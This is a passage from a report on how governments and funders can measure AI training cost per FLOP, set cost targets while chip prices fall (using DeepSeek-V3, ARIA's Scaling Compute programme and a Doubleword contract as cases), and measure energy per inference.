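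Chips also do less arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because producing text one token at a time leaves them idle more often. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they give 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix, which suggests that people outside the companies know little about the true figure. At $2 an hour and 10 per cent utilisation, 10¹⁸ FLOP on an H800 would cost about $5.60, more than three times the V3 figure. A developer that moved money from pretraining into reinforcement learning could therefore appear to have become less efficient even if its model improved.

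When a model trains on synthetic data, meaning text written by another model, it can be unclear whose operations to count. The EU guidelines say developers must include the computing used for synthetic data as well as for fine-tuning, according to PPC Land. That is hard if the developer bought the text from another company, since it pays by the token and may never learn how many FLOP were used to generate it.

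For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then trained one final model to imitate them all. A count that covered only the final model would leave out the specialists' training, although the final model got much of its skill from them.

### Which costs to include

The measurement boundary of a cost figure is the set of costs it includes. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated training costs using three different boundaries, drawing on records of chips, prices and staff.

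**Rental price of the final run.** This method multiplies the chip-hours used by the hourly cloud price of a chip. It needs little data and treats developers that own their chips the same as those that rent them. The rental price also covers the cloud company's electricity, buildings and profit. It usually overstates costs for developers that own their hardware or have a private deal. Cottier and colleagues found that this method gave costs about twice as high, on average, as their estimates of what the hardware itself cost.

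**Hardware written off over its life, plus energy.** A chip still has value when a training run ends, so this boundary charges the run only for the value the chip lost during it. Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware loses about 28 per cent of its value in a year. At that rate, for example, a chip worth $30,000, including its share of the servers and network, would cost the run about $1.10 an hour before electricity. Cottier and colleagues prefer this boundary for the largest models because it comes closer to what big developers pay. But an auditor needs purchase records as well as computer logs, and has to rely on an assumption about how fast chips lose value. The method also leaves out the cost of idle chips, because it charges only for the hours a run uses.

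The cost of a training run depends heavily on whether it includes the full purchase price of the hardware or only the share written off during the run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the chips and other equipment for training GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the final run cost $40 million, including energy. The first figure applies to a developer that must buy a cluster, while the second is closer to the cost for a developer that already has one.

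**Full development** adds the cost of experiments, failed runs and staff. Cottier and colleagues applied this boundary to four models and found that researchers and engineers accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the total cost, including their equity. They assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final training run.

Later evidence suggests that the multiple can be much higher. Denain and Wu compared companies' total spending on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. The final runs made up 9.6 per cent of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies, so the total was about four to ten times the cost of the final runs. The two studies don't measure quite the same thing, since a company's research budget also pays for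 work unrelated to its next model. The later comparison also covers only three companies, and MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model whose cost is very uncertain.

A government should use full development cost to estimate how much money a new laboratory would need, but it is a poor numerator for cost per FLOP. Somebody has to decide how much of the cost of failed experiments and researchers' salaries to assign to a particular model, and a laboratory that explored widely before training would look wasteful next to one that copied its methods. Cottier and colleagues wanted better evidence before recommending full development cost as the default. For the example programme, the rental boundary is the most practical if the contract fixes the hourly price.

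### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek used the rental boundary, multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed $2 per chip-hour to get $5.576 million. Dividing that by 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP gives about $1.70 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. The table shows how the result changes under different defensible choices, using the range of hourly prices that Denain and Wu consider plausible.

| Choice | Cost | FLOP | Cost per 10¹⁸ FLOP |
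|---|---|---|---|
| All hours at $2, rule of six | $5.58 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.70 |
| Pretraining hours only | $5.33 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.62 |
| Attention included in the FLOP | $5.58 million | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $1.51 |
| Chip-hour at $1.50 | $4.18 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.27 |
| Chip-hour at $3 | $8.36 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $2.55 |

The usual figure of $1.70 is slightly inconsistent because the cost includes the hours after pretraining, but the rule of six counts only the pretraining tokens. The $1.62 in the second row is more consistent. The difference hardly matters for V3, but it would matter for a model with a long reinforcement-learning stage.

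Estimates of training cost depend heavily on the assumed hourly price of chips. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently used general formulas to predict that a model like V3 should need 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours, both close to DeepSeek's figures. But it put the training cost at only $2.9 million, or $1.00 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, because it assumed a price of about $1.16 per chip-hour.

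DeepSeek's report on V3 states that the $5.576 million covers only the model's official training, and excludes earlier research and experiments on its design, methods and data. Many people still took the figure for the whole cost of creating the model when it made headlines in January 2025.

In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis called the headline figure wrong and compared it to quoting the price of one part as the price of the whole product. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history, and estimated its total investment in servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

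These numbers are consistent with DeepSeek's because they measure different things. The $5.576 million is what it would cost to rent the chips for one successful run, for someone who already knew what to do. SemiAnalysis was estimating what a company has to spend to become capable of such a run. DeepSeek shared its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two used them for trading, research and serving customers as well as for training. Dividing $1.6 billion by V3's FLOP would give a cost of nearly $490 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, but that figure would be meaningless because most of the work those servers do in their lifetime is unrelated to V3.

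Epoch AI found no sign that DeepSeek had underreported its chip-hours, and thought the number was, if anything, rather high for a model of this design.

### What other developers disclose

Few developers publish enough for anyone to repeat this exercise. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, includes a table of what developers have disclosed about training, and many of its cells are blank.

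Apertus, a Swiss public model, is one of the better cases. It has 70 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token, and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its developers reported about 6 million chip-hours on H200s, which have the same peak arithmetic speed as the H800, so utilisation was about 30 per cent. The table has no cost for Apertus, but at DeepSeek's rate of $2 per chip-hour it would be $1.90 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, close to V3's.

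For gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the table gives 2.1 million H100 hours but no token count, so a model-based FLOP count is impossible. At $2 an hour, and with Denain and Wu's range for pretraining utilisation, the cost could be from $1.60 to $3.75 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. MiniMax disclosed that the reinforcement-learning stage of its M1 model used 512 H800s for three weeks and cost $0.53 million. Developers rarely price that stage separately, but without a FLOP count the figure cannot be converted to a cost per FLOP.

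DeepSeek now discloses less about training than it used to. Its model card for V4, published in April (DeepSeek, 2026), gives no training compute, chip-hours or cost. V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens imply about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining compute, three times V3's, but cost per FLOP cannot be calculated without a cost figure.

For the largest American developers, the public figures are mainly company totals. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, puts Anthropic's spending on training at $4.1 billion in 2025, out of expenses of about $9.7 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure. These totals show how fast spending is growing, but nobody can divide them among individual models. A funder that wants a developer's cost per FLOP will have to write the disclosure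 into the contract.

### Lowering the ratio without progress

A developer under pressure to meet the example programme's first milestone can lower its cost per FLOP in several ways without getting better at training models. Each leaves signs that an attentive funder could notice.

One way to game the measure is to add useless computation. This lowers the measured cost per FLOP only if the extra operations run while the chips would otherwise be waiting, because if they take extra time, the bill rises in proportion. Suppose DeepSeek had made its chips multiply random numbers during those pauses, raising utilisation from 33 to 50 per cent. On a hardware-based count, the cost would have fallen from $1.70 to $1.12 per 10¹⁸ FLOP without any change to V3. The model-based count would still be 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the gap between the two counts would reveal the useless computation.

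A programme can also lower its cost per FLOP by choosing a wasteful design. Mixture-of-experts models are hard to run at high utilisation because their chips spend so much time passing data to one another. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, tends to keep the chips busier and can achieve a lower cost per FLOP. But Zhao and colleagues count 2,448 billion FLOP per token for a dense model with 405 billion parameters, about ten times as many as for V3. Counting FLOP from the model doesn't reveal this waste, because all the operations are genuine, so the funder would see it only in the total bill.

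Switching to a lower-precision number format can cut the cost per FLOP by up to half in one step. The saving can be real. In trials on two smaller models, Zhao and colleagues found that 8-bit training reduced relative accuracy by less than 0.25 per cent. A funder may be happy to pay for such a change, but it should know that it is paying for a change of format, and that the developer can't repeat it many times before the numbers become too crude to train with. The training code records the format, and a contract can require a separate cost figure for each one.

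A developer can also move costs outside the boundary. It can label a failed run as research, get free chips from a parent company, or buy synthetic data ready-made. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, between 77 and 90 per cent of research computing already fell outside the final runs, a category large enough to absorb relabelled runs. The developer's total spending doesn't fall as a result, and its company accounts will show this.

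The easiest way to meet the milestone without using fewer chip-hours per FLOP is to change the assumed rental price. A developer that priced its first run at $3 per chip-hour and its last at $1.50, both plausible prices, would halve its reported cost per FLOP and meet the milestone even though its chip-hours per FLOP were unchanged. Developers should therefore always report chip-hours alongside dollars.

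The funder can close most of these gaps by rewording the milestone. It could require the developer to halve the cost per FLOP of a complete training run, including reinforcement learning and synthetic data. The contract would specify a model-based FLOP count, a number format and an hourly price for each type of chip. That wording would be much harder to game. It would also show how little of the result the developer controls. With the same chips at the same price, the developer could halve the cost only by doubling utilisation. Starting from V3's 33 per cent, that means 66 per cent, far above the 40 per cent that Berg and Ho assumed for a large national project. In practice, most of the saving would have to come from newer or cheaper chips, which are coming whether or not the programme exists.

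Even a perfectly audited cost per FLOP would measure only the price of computation. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computing to train as DeepSeek's V3, according to Epoch AI, and did significantly worse on benchmarks. If Meta and DeepSeek had paid the same price per FLOP, they would have scored the same on this metric, even though DeepSeek would have trained the better model for about half the money.

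## Setting cost targets while prices are falling

A baseline is the value a metric would have without the programme, including its expected change over time. For a cost target, that expected change can be larger than any reduction the developer achieves. The first draft milestone of the invented example programme, to halve training cost per FLOP in 24 months, compares the developer's future cost with its present cost. The funder needs to compare that future cost with what the same computing would have cost in month 24 without the programme.

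### How fast chips get cheaper

A series that Epoch AI published in 2026 can supply much of that comparison. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold by the money buyers spent on them:

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

The calculation covers 24 types of chip. Each chip counts in proportion to the money spent on it, so an excellent chip that few people buy barely affects the average. "Performance" is the chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that doubles its speed by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers scores the same in both formats.

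In constant 2025 dollars, a dollar bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and about 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. A trend fitted to all twelve quarters rises by 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent.

Until mid-2024, when most spending went on Nvidia's H100, performance per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which took nearly four-fifths of spending by the end of 2025. The H100's price fell only from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Discounts on old chips contributed little to the improvement, so the baseline for a two-year contract depends largely on whether a new generation arrives in time.

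Comparisons between manufacturers need more care because the series prices their chips differently. Nvidia sells its chips to other companies, so the series uses the prices customers pay, which include Nvidia's profit. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own use and for rent through their clouds, so Epoch AI used what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e in late 2025 bought 5.9 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100, while a dollar spent on Nvidia's newer GB300 bought 2.3 times as much. Some of the gap between the two reflects the chips' design, and some arises because only Nvidia's price includes the designer's profit. A developer that rents Google's chips also pays Google's margin, so its cost advantage will be smaller.

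This problem affects the overall average less. The TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 accounted for about 5 per cent of spending in the last quarter, and leaving them out would lower that quarter's average by about 6 per cent. The full effect is harder to work out because the series groups Google's other chips with those of several other makers. A change in what buyers are allowed to purchase can shift the average as much. In early 2025, a tenth of spending went on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American limits on exports to China. Without it, the average would have been about 9 per cent higher.

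### Testing the first draft milestone

Halving a cost in 24 months requires performance per dollar to grow by 41 per cent a year. The table applies four growth rates from the series to two imaginary teams. One team only replaces its chips with new ones. The other also raises its utilisation from 33 to 50 per cent, which would be excellent engineering.

| Yearly growth in chip performance per dollar | What a dollar buys after 24 months | Cost per FLOP, new chips only | Cost per FLOP, new chips and better utilisation |
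|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (2023 to mid-2024) | 1.12 times as much | Down 11% | Down 41% |
| 36% (low end of interval) | 1.85 times | Down 46% | Down 64% |
| 49% (fitted trend) | 2.22 times | Down 55% | Down 70% |
| 66% (high end of interval) | 2.76 times | Down 64% | Down 76% |

Whether a team meets the draft milestone depends, in effect, on Nvidia's release schedule. If hardware performance per dollar rises by 49 per cent a year, the team that only bought newer hardware earns the tranche, while at 6 per cent even the excellent team misses it. The result also depends on whether the milestone adjusts for inflation. Without that adjustment, the fitted trend is 45 per cent a year, which would cut the first team's cost by 52 per cent, only just enough to pass.

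The managers could instead require a gain over the published index:

highest cost allowed = starting cost × (index at start / index at test) × (1 − required gain)

Suppose the developer starts at DeepSeek-V3's $1.70 per 10¹⁸ FLOP and must beat the index by 20 per cent. If the index rises 2.22-fold, the baseline falls to $0.77 and the target is $0.61. If it rises only 1.12-fold, the baseline is $1.51 and the target is $1.21. In both cases, the team with better utilisation meets the target and the team that only bought new chips does not. Cutting the cost by 20 per cent is equivalent to raising utilisation from 33 to about 41 per cent.

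The contract should use the index's published values rather than its fitted trend. The series rose 2.5-fold from its first quarter to its last, or about 40 per cent a year, compared with 49 per cent for the trend. The contract should also weight the developer's FLOP by their number of bits, as the index does. Otherwise a developer could beat the index by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. Payment may also have to wait for data. Epoch AI stopped the series at the end of 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters were incomplete.

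An index of new chips is the wrong baseline for a developer that has to keep using old ones. If the funder supplies the machines, or the developer can't afford to replace its own, it is fairer to compare its costs with what the same work cost on the same machines at the start. The index also covers only the peak speed and price of the chips, and servers, networks and cooling can get cheaper at a different rate.

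### ARIA's thousandfold target

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, responded to this problem by setting a much larger target. Its Scaling Compute programme aimed to cut the hardware cost of training large AI models by a factor of more than 1,000, and to show that this was possible without relying mainly on the most advanced chip factories.

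The programme's target was originally for energy efficiency. *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost* (Bramhavar, 2023), the programme director's thesis, expressed it as a number of operations per second per watt, but left open whether this was far enough beyond what industry would reach in three to five years. After consulting experts, Bramhavar chose training cost instead, because most hardware research already focused on inference and because training determines what models can do.

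ARIA defined that cost using MLPerf Training, a set of industry benchmarks that measure how long a computer system takes to train a given model to a stated quality. ARIA's call for proposals, *Scaling compute* (2024), picked three MLPerf workloads and set time and cost targets for each. MLPerf does not report prices, so ARIA had to add them.

ARIA's worked example was a GPT workload, a short stretch of training a very large language model. A system with 512 H100s had finished it in 58.3 minutes, and ARIA put the total cost at £4.4 million. Nearly all of that must be the price of the machines, because renting 512 chips for that long at $2 an hour each would cost only about $1,000. A target based on purchase price alone could be met by a cheap machine that took months to do the job, which is a good reason to set a time limit as well. ARIA acknowledged that its figure left out items such as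 network switches, optical cables and cooling, so a new design would look worse than it was if its own estimate included them.

From the start, ARIA planned for an outside team to re-examine the workloads and costs every six months, and reserved the right to change the targets at the end of each phase. Its first request for such a team, *Scaling compute* (June 2024), offered up to £1 million and described the programme's fixed targets as "in reality, moving targets".

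#### What changed within a year

By February 2025, the targets had begun to look dated. *Moving Targets in AI* (Bramhavar, 2025) pointed to OpenAI's release of reasoning models and DeepSeek's subsequent advances in training. Reasoning models gain much of their ability from extra computation when they answer, so pretraining was no longer the only way to improve a model. DeepSeek showed that better algorithms could substantially improve the training of models far larger than the GPT-3 model in ARIA's workloads. The programme had planned for one kind of training cost, but its hardware would now have to handle pretraining, fine-tuning and long stretches of inference, which make different demands on a chip.

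Bramhavar asked the 12 funded teams whether ARIA should replace the cost targets with a hardware measure such as operations per watt. Such a measure has the advantage that a chip's specifications don't change when a laboratory publishes a new model, but the teams overwhelmingly wanted to keep cost. They argued that specifications leave out many aspects of what a technology can do, and that cost matters more than any other single metric in deciding whether people adopt it, provided the estimate includes every cost. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026) later gave the example of an improvement in one component, which can disappear once engineers put the component in a full rack with memory, networking and cooling.

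Keeping cost as a target meant tracking it as prices fell. The teams asked for continuous tracking of the cost of existing commercial hardware and quick assessments of new models and algorithms. The resulting request for proposals, ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2025), offered one team up to £2 million for work from May 2025 to September 2027. The team was to deliver quarterly reports, alternating between selecting current models and measuring their cost on commercial chips. It would estimate the cost of pretraining, fine-tuning and inference, but full-scale training of large models was beyond the budget. ARIA wanted the reports and code to be openly licensed so that other researchers could use the same baseline.

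#### The benchmark that followed

The main public result appears to be TEAS, a benchmark that the University of Edinburgh, its supercomputing centre EPCC and Imperial College London released in September 2026 with money from the programme. According to EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), the benchmark runs realistic tasks, including some where an AI agent uses other software, on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Tenstorrent and Cerebras. It records cost, speed and energy efficiency, and estimates what each system would cost to rent or buy. The method resembles that of *MoE-CAP* (2025), which counts the cost of processors, memory and the links between them, whereas many benchmarks count only the main AI chips.

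TEAS works well for its own purpose, but it doesn't answer the question ARIA asked in 2024. It measures inference, so it can't show how far the cost of training the three original workloads has fallen. It also presents a range of trade-offs rather than a single number, because the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest. That is sensible for hardware buyers, but a contract that pays for beating the baseline would have to be based on one of those trade-offs. EPCC still plans to add measured energy use, more samples and independent reproduction of the results.

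The evaluators partly overlap with the people they help to evaluate. Edinburgh and Imperial also share one of the 12 research projects, which ARIA's *A deep dive on Scaling Compute* (2024) describes as software for simulating new hardware. Luo Mai of Edinburgh co-leads that project, and his *Awards & Honors* page lists a second ARIA project from 2025, "Benchmarking AI Evolution". The 2024 call would have barred a funded team from the evaluator's role, but the 2025 request doesn't repeat the rule. The conflict is milder than if the evaluators were building a rival chip, and outsiders can use the openly licensed code to check their work.

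#### The target today

ARIA has kept its thousandfold target more consistently than its description of which cost to cut. The programme's main page, ARIA's *Scaling Compute*, now describes the goal as cutting the cost of "AI hardware" and doesn't mention training. In September, ARIA described the original aim as a thousandfold cut in the cost of running large-scale AI. The archived funding page, ARIA's *Scaling Compute*, keeps the older wording about training and says that changes in hardware and techniques require "a constant recalibration of our targets".

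Even with the wording settled, the target would depend on the starting date. The programme's maximum term is four years, in which chip performance per dollar would rise nearly fivefold at 49 per cent a year. A thousandfold gain over the market of 2028 would therefore be almost a 5,000-fold gain over that of 2024. This ambiguity does little harm in exploratory research, where a new kind of chip that achieved a tenth of either target would be remarkable, but it would do a lot of harm in a contract that released money only once the gain reached 1,000-fold.

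ARIA is now putting much of its money into comparing experimental AI hardware directly with commercial systems. ARIA's *The Scaling Inference Lab* describes a testbed run by the non-profit company CommonAI, with £50 million from the agency and £20 million from the government's business and science department. A new experimental rack built around one unproven technology is due every six months, and the lab compares the whole system with commercial ones. The first clusters test older and cheaper chips working in sequence, mixtures of different processors, optical switches, and a chip from the British firm Lumai that computes with light.

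Such a comparison needs no forecast, because the baseline is whatever a customer could buy at the time of the test. But it costs far more than looking up an index, and the result depends on how well the lab tunes the commercial system. A funder could pay for this test when a large tranche depends on it and use an index for smaller tranches.

### The cost of a fixed level of quality

The cost of training a model to a fixed quality reflects better algorithms, which chip indices leave out. MLPerf Training is a limited version of this measure. A run counts only if the model reaches the required quality, but the benchmark also fixes which model to train. A programme that lets developers choose the model gives them more room to improve, but its baseline needs to include improvements in other people's methods as well as in chips.

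How quickly that baseline can fall is clearest in inference, where companies publish their prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for them, then fitted an equation of this form:

log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

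The logit, log(score / (1 − score)), stretches the ends of the scale, so moving from 98 to 99 per cent counts for more than moving from 50 to 51. The coefficient c measures how fast the cost changes for models with the same score.

Gundlach and colleagues focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Among these, the cost of achieving a given score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.4 to 11.5. On competition mathematics, it fell 11.7-fold a year. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, was a 4.7-fold annual fall, but it rests on 13 data points and its interval is wide enough to include a price rise. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the trend as a five- to tenfold fall each year. When they included all models, the cost on GPQA-Diamond fell more slowly, by 3.8-fold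 a year.

To separate the causes, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of computing. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed about a threefold fall in price each year to better algorithms. On these figures, a funder that set a cost target for a fixed level of quality and adjusted it only for chip prices would miss most of the decline.

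The rate at which prices fell also depended heavily on the quality required, so a rate measured at one level is a poor guide to another. For the highest band of scores on the science test, prices fell 31-fold a year, but for the lowest band they fell only 1.7-fold. The cost of running the best available models rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. A ministry's costs would therefore have fallen if it had a fixed need, such as translating leaflets accurately, but risen if it always wanted the best model.

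Fixed-quality cost becomes less useful as its test ages. The questions may leak into training data, and developers learn to build small models that do well on that test and little else. Even a test without these problems can end up measuring a level of quality that nobody wants any more. MLPerf's June 2026 round added training tests based on DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model, and Digital Applied (2026) now regards results on the older Llama models as mainly historical. The hardware that a funded team must beat has also improved. In November 2025, insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) reported that results on two generative AI tests had improved since the previous round faster than Moore's law, the long-standing trend in chip progress.

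Replacing an old test with a new one breaks the cost series, because the new quality level has no earlier price to compare against. A funder can link the two series by measuring the same systems on both tests before dropping the old one. For a 24-month programme, it may be simpler to choose a demanding test at the start and end the milestone when the programme ends.

### The Doubleword contract

The British government will pay Doubleword £2 million over 18 months to give government access to leading open-weight models on computers in the UK. The company aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output, according to the Cabinet Office.

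Doubleword's aim of a twofold reduction in 18 months looks modest beside the falling price of a given benchmark result, but the two probably use different units. At 5- to 10-fold a year, that price would fall about 11- to 32-fold over the same period. The announcement doesn't define a unit of AI output. If it means a token, the target wouldn't count savings from newer models that answer the same question with fewer tokens, or from small models that become as good as large ones. Those improvements account for much of the fall that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Their prices also reflect competition between providers, whereas Doubleword's figure may refer to its own running costs.

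Chip prices offer a closer comparison. If performance per dollar grows by 49 per cent a year, a dollar buys 1.8 times as much performance after 18 months, which would cut the cost of the same computation by 45 per cent. Most of the promised saving could therefore come from newer chips if Doubleword can move to them. Achieving the same 50 per cent saving on machines the government already owns would be a much better result, because all of it would have to come from software.

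How demanding the target is also depends on the starting point. The Cabinet Office says the work builds on an earlier project on Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer, where Doubleword tripled this kind of efficiency. Tripling efficiency cuts the cost per unit by two-thirds. If the baseline is the same machine before that project, the company has already met the new target, but if the baseline is set after the project, the company would have to make the system six times as efficient as it was originally.

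A clear contract would specify the model, the minimum quality of its answers, the response speed and the hardware, and require a comparison of the cost with a published price on the day of the test. SemiAnalysis' *Chip performance per dollar* is one possible source, with costs per million tokens for many open models on different chips at a chosen response speed. Its figures assume the costs of a large cloud company that owns its hardware, so a fair comparison for a small British supplier would need an agreed adjustment.

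## Measuring energy per inference

The second draft milestone of the invented example programme is to cut energy per inference tenfold. It has no deadline and, like the announcement of Doubleword's contract, doesn't define its unit.

Engineers usually give the energy of an AI task in watt-hours (Wh) or joules (J). A device that draws one watt for an hour uses one watt-hour, or 3,600 joules. Published figures for one short chatbot answer range from about 0.03 Wh to more than 3 Wh. Model size explains some of this hundredfold spread. Much of the rest comes from choices about the unit of work, the equipment counted, the workload, how busy the machines are, and the statistic reported.

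### The choices behind a figure

The functional unit of an energy figure is the piece of work it refers to, such as a token, a prompt or a completed task. *Energy per Successful Goal* (Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that failed a reasoning problem twice and solved it on the third attempt. The agent used 487 J over 21 calls to the model, an average of 23 J per call. The successful attempt alone used 159 J, but solving the problem took all 487 J. If a funder paid for lower energy per call, the developer could earn the money by splitting the same work into more calls.

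The measurement boundary for energy is the list of equipment counted. AI chips do most of the arithmetic, but they need ordinary processors and memory, and the building needs cooling and power conversion. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) puts AI chips at 50 to 70 per cent of a data centre's energy, so a figure for the chips alone may leave out up to half. Other figures have a wider boundary. Epoch AI's figure of about 0.6 Wh for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

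Data-centre operators summarise the energy for cooling and power conversion in one ratio, power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total energy used by the data centre / energy used by its computers

At a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2, the rest of the building uses 20 kilowatt-hours (kWh) for every 100 the computers use. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate inference, cites an industry average of about 1.56 and values below 1.1 at the best sites.

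A low PUE doesn't show that the computers use electricity efficiently. SIGARCH, the computer architecture group of the Association for Computing Machinery, points out that the ratio improves when the computers use more electricity for the same service. Suppose wasteful software raised the computers' consumption from 100 to 150 kWh while the rest of the building stayed at 20 kWh. PUE would improve from 1.2 to 1.13, but the electricity bill would rise by 42 per cent.

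Energy per inference depends on the workload because longer answers take more computation, and reasoning adds to their length. Fortune (2025) reported a test by the AI Energy Score project in which reasoning models used 30 times more energy on average than models without reasoning, or with it switched off. *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2025) found that making a one-billion-parameter model reason step by step through multiple-choice questions raised its energy use more than a hundredfold, though in several subjects its accuracy rose by 5 per cent or less. An eight-billion-parameter model did better in every subject and used only 35 to 65 per cent more energy than the small model did without reasoning. The smallest model is therefore not always the most energy-efficient. A contract also has to fix the prompts so that systems can be compared.

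The energy used per inference can depend as much on how busy the machines are as on the model. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which takes energy. If the chip processes several requests together, known as batching, one reading serves all of them. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) modelled this effect for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Going from 4 requests at a time to 8 cut the energy per prompt by about 45 per cent, and going from 8 to 16 cut it by a further 43 per cent. But large batches need many simultaneous users and can make each user wait longer. Operators also keep spare machines running for sudden peaks and breakdowns, and these draw power while idle. A hospital's translation service, for example, would have small batches and idle machines every night.

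The last step is to summarise the many readings as one number. A few very long requests can greatly raise the mean (the total energy divided by the number of requests) but barely affect the median (the middle value).

### Google's production study

Most public estimates come from calculations or laboratory tests. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, metered a working service instead, the Gemini chatbot. They listed every model behind it, including the small ones that rank answers or route prompts, and worked out which machines ran each model. They then took power readings at the machines' power supplies and recorded how long each machine was working or idle. After adding the data centres' overhead, they divided by the number of prompts over a day or more:

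energy per prompt = sum over machines and hours of (power × time × PUE) / number of prompts

Elsworth and colleagues calculated that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh. A narrower method, common in benchmarks, gave 0.10 Wh.

| Component | Full method (Wh) | Narrower method (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 | Not counted |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | Not counted |
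| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 | Not counted |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The energy figure for the chips differs between the columns because the narrower method used only the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt. Of the 0.14 Wh difference between the two totals, 0.10 Wh comes from leaving out other equipment and 0.04 Wh from using only the most efficient sites.

Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, which implies a starting figure of about 8 Wh. They attribute a 23-fold reduction to better models and a 1.4-fold reduction to keeping machines busier. The comparison covers whatever models and prompts the service handled in each month, so it doesn't show how far energy fell for the same prompts at the same quality. Still, if a large company can report a 33-fold fall in one year, the developer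 in the example programme may be able to achieve a tenfold cut with no deadline just by waiting.

The study excludes training, external networks and users' own devices. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, praised its detail but noted that it never precisely defines a prompt and covers only text in the Gemini app, leaving out products such as the AI summaries in Google Search. He also wanted percentiles and energy per token, since a median can hide the heaviest requests. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement because only Google has the readings.

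### What other estimates add

*TokWatt* (Bahi, October 2026) collects 134 published energy estimates from 13 sources in an open database. Each entry records the functional unit and which parts of the system its source counted. Bahi scaled the estimates to a common boundary of the whole server plus cooling and power conversion. Estimates that counted only AI chips were multiplied by 1.72, the ratio of 0.24 to 0.14 Wh in Google's study. That ratio is slightly too high because it includes idle machines, which Bahi's boundary excludes, but only three estimates needed it.

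Scaling cannot correct for how busy the machines were. When Bahi applied the multiplier to Google's narrower figure of 0.10 Wh, it gave 0.17 Wh, well below the 0.24 Wh that Google found with its full method.

The 33 estimates for a short chat answer differ by a factor of 100 even after scaling. But the five that describe the default model of ChatGPT or Gemini, or a typical large deployment, lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh, a factor of 1.8. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft study, reports a median of 0.31 Wh per query and found that prominent estimates based on unrealistic conditions were 4 to 20 times too high. The agreement among the five is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because only Google's figure comes from meters. OpenAI's chief executive stated another without giving a method, and the other three are calculations whose assumptions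 may overlap.

The table gives Bahi's typical values for some common tasks.

| Task | Typical energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Estimates used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 7 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 3 |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 3 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 10 |
| One short video | 124 | 4.3–944 | 3 |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 1 |

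Nine of the ten estimates for a reasoning answer come from *How Hungry is AI?* and share its assumptions, so the number of estimates can overstate how much independent evidence there is.

#### Evidence on agents

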